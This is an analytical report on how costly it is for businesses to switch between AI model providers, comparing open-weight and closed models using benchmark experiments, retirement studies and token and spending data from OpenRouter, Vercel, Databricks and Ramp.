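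A specialised harness can raise a model's score more than a general one. In *SpatialBench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% on biology data analysis in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a harness built for the field. A company that owns such a harness can use it with another developer's model, but will probably have to adjust it. Fine-tuned models are harder to move between harnesses. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on records from one harness scored as much as 29 points lower in another.

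### Upgrades also cost money

Customers of closed labs have to change models even if they stay with the same developer, because the labs retire old versions. Verint faces this about once a year. It had to test Anthropic's newer Claude 4.5 Haiku in the same way as Qwen, so it would have needed to do most of the testing even if it had stayed with Anthropic. The newer Claude was the most accurate candidate but was in a higher price tier than the model Verint was replacing.

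Upgrades can also break things that used to work. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three benchmarks, but the newer model became reliably worse on 5% to 8% of the questions. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points, though nearly all of that loss disappeared when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A program that reads the replies may still fail on those differences, so formatting can be a problem both for customers who upgrade and for those who leave.

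In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how software projects on GitHub responded when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. Projects that used only prompts added a median of six lines of code. The median was 63 for agents, 155 for systems that search documents and 693 for those with fine-tuned models. An estimated 82% of projects changed models only after the shutdown date, often because something had stopped working.

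Of the changes that named a new model, only 8% went to another developer, and a further 16% added a second developer alongside the first. Lock-in could explain this, but so could satisfaction, and changing a version number is the easiest repair. Public code projects may also behave differently from large businesses. (How quickly old versions lose users is a matter for market data.)

The support company's move to Kimi would cost $60,000 and save $4,000 a month, so it would pay for itself in 15 months. But if the company has to replace its Claude model anyway, and upgrading to the next Claude would cost $45,000, moving to Kimi costs only $15,000 more and pays for itself in less than four months. The $45,000 is invented, because none of these experiments measured the labour of both upgrading and switching to another company's model on the same system. A company can reuse some of what it learns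 from changing models. The software firm Tursio spent a couple of months on its first change of model, and *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that a structured method cut this to a couple of weeks.

A company that runs an open-weight model in-house avoids forced upgrades, but a company that pays a provider to host the model has less control over changes. During the work for *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, a change to the system serving a hosted Qwen model made the model worse at using tools.

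### What benchmarks miss

Most of these tests use programming tasks, puzzles or questions with known answers, partly because software can score the results. A live support system also receives angry messages, vague questions and requests that no tester thought of. Even Verint used only English questions to compare models for a service that supports several languages. A replacement model that matches the old one's average score may still make a rare but expensive mistake, such as refunding the wrong customer.

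Benchmarks rarely measure the hours that staff spend on approvals, retraining and repairs, although those hours may account for most of the switching cost. Later surveys and accounts from companies that switched can provide some of this information.

Kim found that about 8% of genuine migrations followed a fault that had produced no visible error. In one application that identified dog breeds, the code hid failed requests and returned "Golden Retriever" for every photograph.

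## Statistical studies of how buyers choose between open and closed models

Experiments can show that a cheaper model would do a company's work, but not why the company hasn't switched to it. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, gives an example with two closed models. In spring 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark with its reasoning mode off. Google's new Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Customers of the gateway OpenRouter can switch models by editing one line of code, yet they used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, that customers may have trusted the brand, or that their coding tools may have worked best with it.

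Sales records look the same whether customers are locked in or prefer Claude, which economists call an identification problem. An experiment could separate the two groups. Researchers would take 1,000 businesses that use Claude and, for a random half, pay engineers to make their software work just as smoothly with Kimi. If 5% of the unassisted businesses and 30% of the assisted ones had moved to Kimi a year later, switching costs would have been holding back about 25% of customers. Most of the assisted businesses that stayed would prefer Claude. Demirer and colleagues describe a related ideal experiment, in which researchers give a new model to some customers at random, but they could not run it.

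The next best evidence would be records that follow each customer over time. Researchers could use them to compare new customers with existing ones, or to see what customers do when a developer retires a model. Anthropic shut down all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, and OpenAI scheduled six older models to stop working on one day in October 2026, according to Kim. Customers have to change models anyway when theirs is retired, so the extra cost of moving to a rival is lower. If sharply more customers left for open-weight models at those times, that would suggest that switching costs had been holding them back.

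Few customers are left by the time a developer announces a model's retirement. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, find that the announcement comes after a median of 11 months, when the model has about a fortieth of its peak share of revenue. The remaining customers are probably the most reluctant to switch, so their choices are a poor guide to how other customers choose.

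### Who buys through OpenRouter

Most of the statistical evidence comes from OpenRouter, because it sells access to nearly every model and publishes how many tokens each one processes. It doesn't publish individual customers' histories, apart from some figures for the largest apps.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter accounted for just under 1% of the market in 2025. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) puts its share at about 2% of global monthly use, based on a dataset that runs to April 2026. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at startups, and about half of their tokens go to programming. Its data leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts and the closed labs' own products, such as ChatGPT. Some popular coding tools, including Cursor, either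 don't use OpenRouter or don't disclose it.

Missing customers could bias the figures in either direction. Businesses that run open-weight models on their own machines don't appear in them, which makes open-weight models look less popular than they are. But a company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic may use OpenRouter only to try other models, which would overstate the share of open-weight models.

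OpenRouter's customers find it unusually easy to switch models, and many chose the service for that reason. Whatever keeps them using closed models probably affects a bank or an insurer at least as strongly. Nagle and Yue make a similar argument when they call their estimates conservative. The argument is reasonable about the direction of the bias, but we can't use it to calculate a bank's switching costs.

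Demirer and colleagues also used firm-level records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, from July 2023 to June 2025. The firms in these records are probably larger and better established than OpenRouter's customers. The only widely used models on Azure in that period were OpenAI's, so the records are of limited use for comparing open-weight and closed models.

### Much cheaper, but a minority of tokens

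Demirer and colleagues compared the input prices of 152 models on sale in December 2025 with their scores on an index of eight benchmarks, controlling for each model's age, developer, ability to reason at length and the amount of text it could take in. At the same score, open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones. Simpler versions of the comparison put the difference as high as 91%. With so few models, the margin of error is wide, roughly 67% to 94%. The 87% estimate also depends on the few developers that sell both kinds of model, because controlling for the developer means comparing models from the same company.

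Demirer and colleagues published a shorter version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 that relies on OpenRouter alone and repeats the figure of about 90%.

Despite their low prices, open-weight models didn't keep the share of use they gained in 2025. Weekly data from Demirer and colleagues (2025) show their share rising from about 25% of tokens in January to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December, although the paper's introduction says it stayed below 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to popular new closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, which was free for a time in the coding app Roo Code.

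The open-weight share can fall like that without anyone abandoning open-weight models. If open-weight models process 45 of every 100 tokens and closed models then add 80 tokens of new work, the open-weight share drops to 45 out of 180, or 25%. Something like this seems to have happened when Grok Code Fast 1 arrived, because use of the other leading models continued on much the same path.

Customers also spent the savings from falling prices on better models. The median benchmark score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average price per token hardly changed. The journal version, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, describes this as firms "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall". A customer who wants the most capable model may ignore a cheap copy of the previous best one, even if switching costs nothing.

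### A $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, and cost roughly six times as much as open-weight models. Open-weight models scored about 90% as high as closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

They then compared the use of individual models in July. After adjusting for benchmark scores, and in some versions for price, a typical open-weight model processed 63% to 88% fewer tokens than a closed one. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open and closed models. The gap may also partly reflect the larger number of open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues counted 434 of them on OpenRouter by December 2025, compared with 217 closed ones, so the average open-weight model would process half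 as many tokens even if both groups processed the same total.

Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved by replacing closed models with better, cheaper open-weight ones. For each closed model in each week from June to August, they searched for an open-weight model with a higher benchmark score and a lower price. If they found one, they calculated the saving from moving all the closed model's tokens to it. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among the qualifying open-weight models.

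OpenRouter's customers spent $49 million in those 14 weeks. The calculated savings ranged from 57% to 80%, with a middle value of 70.6%, or about $34 million. Nagle and Yue applied the 70.6% to an estimated $35.1 billion of spending across the market in 2025, which gives savings of $24.8 billion.

The market total is the least certain part of that figure. It combines the investment firm Menlo Ventures' estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of the year with an assumption of exponential growth that makes the second half three times as large. If spending had continued at the first-half rate, the savings would be about $12 billion. Nagle and Yue also estimated the market in two other ways, and their full range is $20 billion to $48 billion. Large customers often negotiate discounts, so savings calculated from list prices would be too high for them.

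Nagle and Yue also estimated how much open-weight models were already saving their users. Without these models, total spending would have been only 1.0% to 3.5% higher, because closed developers also sell cheap small models. They acknowledge that customers could save some of the $24.8 billion by switching to a newer closed model. That part of the spending comes from using an outdated or oversized model and has little to do with whether the weights are public.

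### Do benchmarks measure what buyers value?

The calculation assumes that an open-weight model with a higher score is better for every task the closed model was used for. One of its examples is Alibaba's Qwen 235B, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 0.75 to 0.67 on GPQA and by 0.52 to 0.46 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. Qwen cost $0.18 per million input tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 was far more popular.

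A company that uses GPT-4.1 to edit a large program may not care much about either score, because GPQA doesn't test programming and competition problems are short and self-contained. Nagle and Yue partly address this by including LM Arena, where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the one they prefer. The savings remain large by that measure, but votes on single chat replies don't measure how often a model breaks a required format or fails halfway through a long task.

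Fradkin also compares two closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the same reasoning, Claude's customers were wasting money, because Gemini was better and cheaper. Gemini gained ground over the following weeks, but Claude kept a large following. Many customers also kept using Claude 3.7 after Anthropic released Claude 4 at nearly the same price with better scores. Benchmarks and prices therefore leave much about buyers' choices unexplained, even when no open-weight model is involved.

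Nagle and Yue also assume that the replacement would need as many tokens as the model it replaces. If Qwen needed three times as many to finish a job, its effective price would be $0.54 and the saving would fall from 91% to 73%. That is still a big saving, so differences in token use alone can't explain the puzzle.

Small differences in quality could explain much more. Suppose a reply to a customer takes 5,000 tokens, mostly instructions and documents, so a million tokens cover 200 replies. Counting input prices only, Qwen saves $1.82 on 200 replies, which pays for about three minutes of an employee's time at $36 an hour. If one reply in 60 needed an extra minute of correction, the saving would be gone. Qwen is more likely to save money on bulk work that nobody checks by hand, such as sorting millions of documents, as long as mistakes cost little.

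The $24.8 billion is therefore best understood as an estimate of what customers paid for everything that price and benchmark scores leave out. Nagle and Yue say much the same. Switching costs are one of ten possible reasons they list for the payment, along with legal accountability, worries about Chinese models, and ignorance of cheaper alternatives. They can't separate these reasons with their data, although the remedies are very different. Accurate information could help a manager who wrongly believes that an open-weight model will expose company data to competitors, but a manager with 200 prompts tuned to GPT-4.1 needs engineers to adapt them.

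A more direct test would have businesses compare replies from an open and a closed model on tasks from their own work, without knowing which model wrote which reply. If they had no preference but still paid for the closed model, the quality of its replies could not be the reason.

### Several models, but mostly one

A business that already uses two models should find it easier to leave either one. In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still relied on a single model for over 90% of their use, though a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were experimenting rather than dividing their work between models.

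These figures probably overstate how many firms had a real alternative to their supplier. Since OpenAI's models dominated Azure, a firm with "several models" could easily have been using two versions of GPT. A firm halfway through an upgrade from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would also count. But a firm that also bought Claude directly from Anthropic would wrongly appear to depend entirely on OpenAI.

Fradkin found a more even mix of models inside four popular apps on OpenRouter. Users of the coding apps Cline and Roo Code relied mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but also made heavy use of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek. However, these totals combine many users, so they don't show whether individuals switch between models. If half of an app's users always chose Claude and half always chose DeepSeek, the app would appear to use both equally even though nobody switched.

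Even a 5% share for a second model can make a firm's threat to leave more credible, but the Azure data can't show whether firms used that threat to get lower prices.

### Where customers go when a price rises

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis (Lisk, 2026), estimates how customers would divide if they left Claude because Anthropic raised its price. They might switch to OpenAI, switch to an open-weight model, or leave OpenRouter altogether.

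The data cover 27 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026. Developers rarely change a model's price after launch, so Lisk couldn't measure how customers respond to such changes. Lisk instead combined each developer's models into up to three products, called Flagship, Balanced and Value. A product's average price changes when models enter or leave it, or when customers shift between its models. This gave 20 products with enough price movement to study, but the results don't apply to any single model.

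Lisk used a standard tool called a nested logit. In an ordinary logit, each buyer gives every product a score based on things like price and quality, plus a random amount for personal taste, and picks the one with the highest score. An awkward consequence is that when one product becomes more expensive, the customers who leave it divide among the others in proportion to how popular those already are. A programmer who gives up Claude would be no more likely to choose another leading coding model than a customer who uses Claude to write fiction would be.

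A nested logit puts similar products into groups and lets customers prefer to stay within a group. Lisk used two groups, open-weight and closed, and estimated this equation:

ln(*s*) − ln(*s*₀) = *α* ln(*p*) + *σ* ln(*w*) + other factors

Here *s* is the product's share of the market, *p* is its price and *w* is its share of its own group. *s*₀ is the share of customers who buy none of the 20 products, called the "outside option". *α* measures the response to price, and *σ* measures how strongly customers keep to one group. When *σ* is zero, the groups don't matter, and as it approaches one, customers stop switching between groups. The other factors include a quality score from LM Arena and a separate adjustment for each week.

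Price and popularity affect each other, so Lisk's estimates rely instead on changes in the number and quality of competing products, which should alter a product's price and its share of its group. This works only if those changes don't affect demand in any other way, which is hard to guarantee when one famous launch can bring a developer many new customers.

The estimate of *σ* was 0.78. On average, a 10% price rise for one product increased the use of another product in the same group by about 1.3%, and of a product in the other group by less than 0.1%. Economists call the percentage response to a 1% price rise the cross-price elasticity. It was 14.9 times as large within groups as across them, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.3 to 49.3. (Lisk's robustness tables give 13.4 for what should be the same calculation, a minor discrepancy next to that interval.)

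Lisk's estimates also imply where a closed product's lost tokens would go if its price rose slightly. The table shows this for a product with a fifth of all closed-model tokens.

| Destination of every 100 tokens lost | If customers spread out by popularity | With Lisk's estimate of *σ* |
|---|---|---|
| Other closed products | 34 | 84 |
| Open-weight products | 12 | 3 |
| Outside option | 54 | 13 |

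The broad pattern is more believable than the ratio of 15 in the last row, which depends on an assumption about the size of the outside option. OpenRouter's data don't include people who buy elsewhere, so Lisk set the outside option at half the market. The ratio barely changes if it is a third, but at 60% the ratio jumps to 52, and at two-thirds *σ* exceeds one, which makes no sense in this kind of model. The true outside option could well be larger than half, since OpenRouter has only 1% or 2% of total AI use.

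The grouping is also an assumption, since Lisk didn't test whether other groupings fit better, such as cheap versus expensive models or coding versus conversational models. Most open-weight models are cheap, so a customer who never considers cheap models would appear in these results as one who never considers open-weight models.

If the division is real, ordinary switching costs don't explain it very well. A customer who moves from Claude to GPT has to adjust prompts and repeat tests, just like one who moves from Claude to Kimi, so high switching costs should discourage both moves. Lisk finds much more movement among closed products than between closed and open ones, which suggests that customers avoid open-weight models for other reasons, such as doubts about quality or about Chinese developers. This argument would be stronger if the results excluded customers who move between products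 from the same company, such as Anthropic or Google, because that change is much easier.

In general, customers didn't respond much to price. Lisk estimates that a developer that raised a product's price by 10% would lose less than 8% of its tokens and so take in more money. A company that cared only about this year's profit would therefore raise its price. Lisk suggests that developers may be keeping prices low to attract customers they expect to lock in later, as the economic theory of switching costs predicts. But the estimate is sensitive to the size of the outside option. If that option is a third of the market, the loss is slightly over 10%, and the low prices no longer need explaining.

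A weak response to price isn't by itself evidence of lock-in. Demirer and colleagues measured how OpenRouter customers choose among sellers of the same open-weight model. These customers can switch sellers and keep the same weights and prompts, yet a seller that charged 10% more sold only about 10% fewer tokens. Some sellers are faster or more reliable than others, and OpenRouter's software often chooses the seller automatically, but customers didn't all move to the cheapest seller even though they had almost nothing to lose by switching.

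### How fast a leading model loses its place

Customers respond much more strongly to better models than to lower prices. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales of the paid models on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026, mainly from archived copies of its website. They treated each version of a model as a separate product. A version's weights never change, so it loses customers only because they find something they like more.

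Among 62 model versions that ranked in the top tenth for capability at launch, the median version lost half its share of revenue in 12 weeks and three-quarters in 20 weeks, measured from the fourth week after launch. After a year it had about 4% of its original share.

Much of the share that leading versions lost was new business that went to other models. OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year. Among versions still on sale a year later, the median one earned only 8% less than before.

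Newer versions from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely customers see them as substitutes. Price cuts had almost no effect. With a different definition of a leading version, the portion taken by rivals falls to about two-thirds.

Fradkin found a different pattern when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet in February 2025, as did Demirer and colleagues. Use of the old version fell almost exactly as use of the new one rose, and use of rival models barely changed. The two findings are compatible because Demirer and colleagues looked only at the 20 days on either side of a launch, when loyal customers upgrade. Zhang and colleagues followed versions for up to a year, long enough for several rivals to release something better and win most of the new work.

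How fast a leading version's share of tokens declines depends on the task. The share halves in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play, where people chat with invented characters. In translation, it doesn't decline.

If switching costs explained these differences, translation should be harder to move than programming. The opposite seems more likely. A translation prompt can be a single sentence, whereas a coding agent has tools, permissions and a harness. The better explanation is that translators don't need the newest model. Demirer and colleagues found that translation customers used the least capable models of any group, at an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, while programmers used the most capable. Once a model translates well enough, a smarter one has little to add. (Coding apps do make it easy to try a new model, which probably speeds up the change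 in programming.)

Zhang and colleagues express this idea in a formula. In a logit, a model's share depends on how its capability compares with that of its rivals. If one model stands still, its share shrinks at the rate

*b* × *r*

where *b* is how much customers care about capability and *r* is how fast rival models improve, with popular rivals counting for more. For translation *b* is close to zero, so the share holds steady however fast the rivals improve. The formula predicts the average rate of decline across 12 kinds of use quite well, including in data that Zhang and colleagues had not used to estimate it.

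The formula fits the data without a term for switching costs, which is some evidence that these costs don't matter much to OpenRouter's customers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because customers who find it hard to move respond less to better models, and this would appear as a low *b*. So here again, a low *b* could mean either that customers are locked in or that they don't care about capability.

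*The AI Colander*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), compares customer retention across industries. After five months, AI models retain from under 10% to about 40% of their initial customers. Business software retains roughly 90%, on what Tunguz calls an aggressive assumption, and mobile games retain a few percent.

These figures understate how well AI developers keep customers. A business that moves from one Claude version to the next counts as a loss for the old version, even though it still pays Anthropic. Under an annual software licence, an upgrade doesn't count as losing a customer.

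A loyal core of customers is not necessarily locked in, either. Suppose 60 of 100 new customers are only curious and leave within a month, while the other 40 stay because the model suits their work. Departures are very high at first and then stop. The same pattern would appear if switching became harder as customers built more around the model. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know whether the 40 would choose the model again if they were starting from scratch.

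### Fast turnover without much crossing

A model version can lose half its share of usage in three months even when hardly anyone switches between closed and open-weight models. Suppose closed models process 75% of tokens, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take turns releasing the best one. Each version's share rises and falls quickly, but the total for closed models stays at 75%. Usage on OpenRouter roughly followed this pattern for much of 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February.

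Lisk estimates how customers respond when a price changes, whereas Zhang and colleagues measure how they respond when a better model appears. A programmer may ignore a 10% discount on DeepSeek but switch to it once it solves problems that Claude can't. Open-weight models could therefore still win customers by improving, even though customers respond weakly to price. Their share of tokens rose to 45% in August 2025, after the release of several stronger models.

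A closed lab's customers leave old versions quickly, so it has to keep releasing better ones. When a rival won those customers in 2025, it was usually another closed developer. Open-weight models matter more to a closed lab in work where capability is no longer important, such as translation. Translation customers already pay very little, and a closed lab can keep them only by selling a cheap model.

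Large companies probably change models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers. Zhang and colleagues expect this of businesses that have tested and approved a particular version, and the late migrations that Kim found in public code projects fit that expectation. Part of the contrast comes from what each study counts. Much of OpenRouter's revenue comes from a few heavy users, who have good reason to keep up to date, while Kim's study gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as an active one.

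Most of these data are also older than the largest shift towards open-weight models. Nagle and Yue's sample ends in September 2025, Demirer and colleagues' in December 2025 and Lisk's in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues have sales data up to October 2026, but estimated their demand equations on data that end in May. Taboga found that by July the leading American companies' closed models had lost most of the token share they held on OpenRouter in early 2025. Applying Lisk's method to the months since February could test whether the division between the two groups has weakened. Finding out how much of the new open-weight use came from businesses that had once paid for Claude or GPT would require customer-level records.

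## Open models' share of tokens and of spending

During 2026, open-weight models went from a minority to a majority of the tokens on two large gateways, OpenRouter and Vercel. On Vercel's gateway, where spending figures are available, they still account for a small share of spending. Databricks, which sells a data platform to businesses, and Ramp, which handles company cards and bills, have published figures on other groups of customers.

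### Two gateways for developers

OpenRouter's customers used 7.49 trillion tokens in the week of January 19, 2026, and 58 trillion in the week of July 20. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62% of the January tokens (4.61 trillion) and 23% of the July tokens (13.19 trillion). So use of these models nearly tripled in six months, while use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold.

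"Everything else" includes closed models from other developers. Tunguz sorted OpenRouter's traffic model by model and found that open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified as open-weight or closed. Tunguz also notes that OpenRouter's rankings leave out direct purchases from the closed labs.

Vercel hosts websites and apps, and its gateway carries tens of trillions of tokens a month, much less than OpenRouter. In June, products for businesses used 46% of the tokens and products for consumers 43%. Unlike OpenRouter's rankings, Vercel's monthly index covers spending as well as tokens. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June and goes back to April, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson,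 2026) gives the August figures. The last column of the table is calculated from the two shares.

| Month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average closed price divided by average open-weight price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | More than 3 |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | More than 9 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |

Other published figures for the same gateway look inconsistent with these, mainly because they cover different dates. Vercel names each index after the month it is published, so the "August" index describes July. The often-quoted figure of 62% of tokens was for a single day, August 22, which Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, called a record. Comparing it with the 8.6% share of spending therefore sets one day in August against the whole of July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are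 Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) puts the token share over the latest two months at about half. The token share has since kept rising and passed 70% for the first time in the index that heise online (2026) reported on October 19.

Vercel's count probably understates the open-weight share. Its July and August indexes include only four developers that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu). The 29% and 36% figures therefore exclude other open-weight models, such as Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS. Vercel also revises its figures for past months, which may be why Kitson gives 13% for April instead of 11%.

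### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Suppose Vercel's customers spent $100 on 100 million tokens in August. They spent $14 on 56 million tokens from open-weight models, or 25 cents per million, and $86 on 44 million tokens from closed models, or about $1.95 per million. A closed-model token therefore cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one, a ratio that Vaughan-Nichols (2026) also calculates in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*.

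In general, if open-weight models have a fraction *t* of the tokens and closed tokens cost *R* times as much, the open-weight share of spending is

*t* / (*t* + *R*(1 − *t*))

When *R* is 7.8, open-weight models with 70% of tokens receive about 23% of spending. They would need nearly 89% of tokens to receive half of spending.

Open-weight models can also gain spending share by becoming more expensive. From April to June, their token share nearly tripled, mostly because of DeepSeek's cheap models, but their spending share stayed under 4%. In July, their spending share more than doubled. Over 90% of that increase came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. These two companies probably threaten closed labs' revenue more than DeepSeek does, because customers use their models for long agent tasks that they used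 to give mainly to closed models.

The same gap between tokens and spending exists between closed labs' own cheap and expensive models. Between September 4 and 16, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol processed 27% of OpenAI's tokens on the gateway and accounted for 71% of spending on its models. Two of OpenAI's cheap models, Luna and Nano, processed more than twice as many tokens as Astra and Sol but brought in about a ninth as much money. So part of the gap between open-weight and closed models is due to price.

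The shares also depend on the type of work. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens that Vercel's customers used for coding, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Across all uses, Anthropic processed 30% of tokens and received 65% of spending. Vercel suggests that buyers first decide how good a model a task needs, then look for a low price among models that meet that standard. If so, DeepSeek and Claude Opus were hardly competing with each other.

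Vercel estimates all these spending figures by multiplying each customer's tokens by the developer's list price, because some customers use the gateway with their own OpenAI or Anthropic accounts and pay those companies directly. If many of these customers have negotiated discounts on closed models, the closed labs' real share of spending is lower than 86%.

### Established companies on Databricks

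Databricks' customers include many established companies, which one might expect to change models more slowly than app developers. Its Unity Gateway gives them access to many models and lets them control what staff spend. The company's AI Index draws on anonymised data from more than 10,000 organisations, according to *IA en entreprise* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026). *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. These companies started later than Vercel's customers, but their open-weight share has grown at a similar pace.

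According to the Databricks index, the 30.9% covers only models that Databricks hosts itself and leaves out requests that Unity Gateway forwards to outside providers. If, for example, customers sent another 50 tokens to Claude and GPT through accounts elsewhere for every 100 on hosted models, the open-weight share of all 150 would be 20.6%. Databricks also counts Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and Gemma as open-weight, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with Vercel's.

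Databricks publishes each developer's share of spending within the closed group and within the open-weight group, but does not compare spending between the two groups. If closed tokens cost six to eight times as much as open-weight ones, as they did on Vercel's gateway in July and August, open-weight models' 30.9% of tokens would account for about 5% to 7% of spending. Blake reports that in early November Anthropic had 61.5% of closed-model tokens and 70.1% of closed-model spending, so its tokens cost about one and a half times as much as those of other closed developers.

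In the index, Databricks also counts how many companies have used two or more providers since July 20. This count would be more useful as evidence on lock-in if it measured current use. A company that tried Kimi for one afternoon in July and has used only Claude since still counts as having two providers in November. A company's number of providers can rise but never fall, so growth in this measure may reflect old experiments.

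### What Ramp's customers pay

Ramp can see payments to AI companies, including subscriptions, whichever gateway a customer uses. Its sample covers more than 70,000 American organisations, many of them in technology (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). It omits large corporations that manage expenses through other companies, such as American Express.

*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of the Ramp customers that bought any AI in July paid a model-serving platform, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms are inference providers that sell access to open-weight models. Nearly 56% of Ramp's customers bought AI in July, so about 3.4% of all its customers paid one of these platforms. The measure misses businesses that use Qwen through Amazon, because they pay an ordinary cloud bill. Even so, it suggests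 that buying open-weight models from specialists is still unusual among American companies.

Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote in August that the growth of open-weight models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic, and that new buyers were still choosing the established American labs. This is some evidence against the idea that lock-in explains those labs' strength, since new buyers aren't locked in yet. However, a company's first AI purchase is often a chat subscription for its staff. That choice depends on the whole product and on what employees already know, so it is weak evidence of which model the company would build into its own software.

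By autumn, spending had almost stopped growing. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October from the month before, to a new peak. Spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, while the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month. If all token spending rose by about 1%, customers must have bought roughly 28% more tokens.

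Open-weight models are only one possible reason for the fall in average price. It also falls when customers choose a closed lab's cheaper model or when the labs cut their prices. In Ramp's data, frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September (Fortune, 2026). But the expensive models Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%. Kharazian also found that customer-service departments' share of the spending Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Customer-service work may suit cheap models, so open-weight developers could do well if it keeps growing.

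Anthropic has stayed ahead of OpenAI in the share of Ramp's customers that pay it, but the margin has hardly changed since July.

| Share of Ramp's customers paying | May | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 43.5% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 39% | 39.7% | 40.6% |

At least 28.6% of Ramp's customers, or half of those that bought any AI, must have paid both companies in October, because the two companies' shares add up to 85.4% and only 56.8% of customers paid for any AI. These businesses can probably move some work between the two fairly easily, but most of them don't pay a model-serving platform. SpaceXAI, another closed developer and the maker of Grok, gained 2.2 percentage points in October alone, more than the model-serving platforms gained in six months.

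A count of businesses is a poor measure of spending, though, because 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. The median firm among the top 1% of spenders pays $10,200 per employee per month for AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. If every firm in that top 1% moved its coding work to Kimi through a model-serving platform, the two labs would lose a lot of revenue, but the 6.1% figure would rise by only about one point.

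### New work and moved work

A closed lab loses token share when a customer moves existing work to an open-weight model, and also when anyone gives new work to one. Only the first shows that the lab failed to keep a customer's work. Knowing the total number of tokens helps a little in telling the two apart. If closed models' share falls from *c*₀ to *c*₁, they process fewer tokens than before only if the new total is less than *c*₀ / *c*₁ times the old one.

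| Source and period | Closed share | Total growth at which closed use stands still | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, January–July | 62% to 23% | 171% | 674% |
| Vercel, June–July | 71% to 64% | 11% | 59% |
| Vercel, July–August | 64% to 44% | 45% | – |
| Databricks, July–November | 92.7% to 69.1% | 34% | – |

(The OpenRouter row covers only closed models from the four American labs.)

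Closed models clearly grew on OpenRouter, and on Vercel's gateway in July. On Vercel, they processed about 43% more tokens in July than in June, and spending on them rose about 30% at list prices, even though their share of both fell. August is less clear, because closed models lost tokens if Vercel's traffic grew by less than 45%. Growth of 45% is plausible, since traffic grew 29% in June and 59% in July.

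If the four American labs had kept 62% of OpenRouter's tokens, they would have processed almost 36 trillion in the July week instead of 13 trillion. The 23 trillion difference shouldn't be counted as lost sales, because a company that pays $500 a month to summarise every customer call with DeepSeek might not summarise them at all if Claude cost $4,000.

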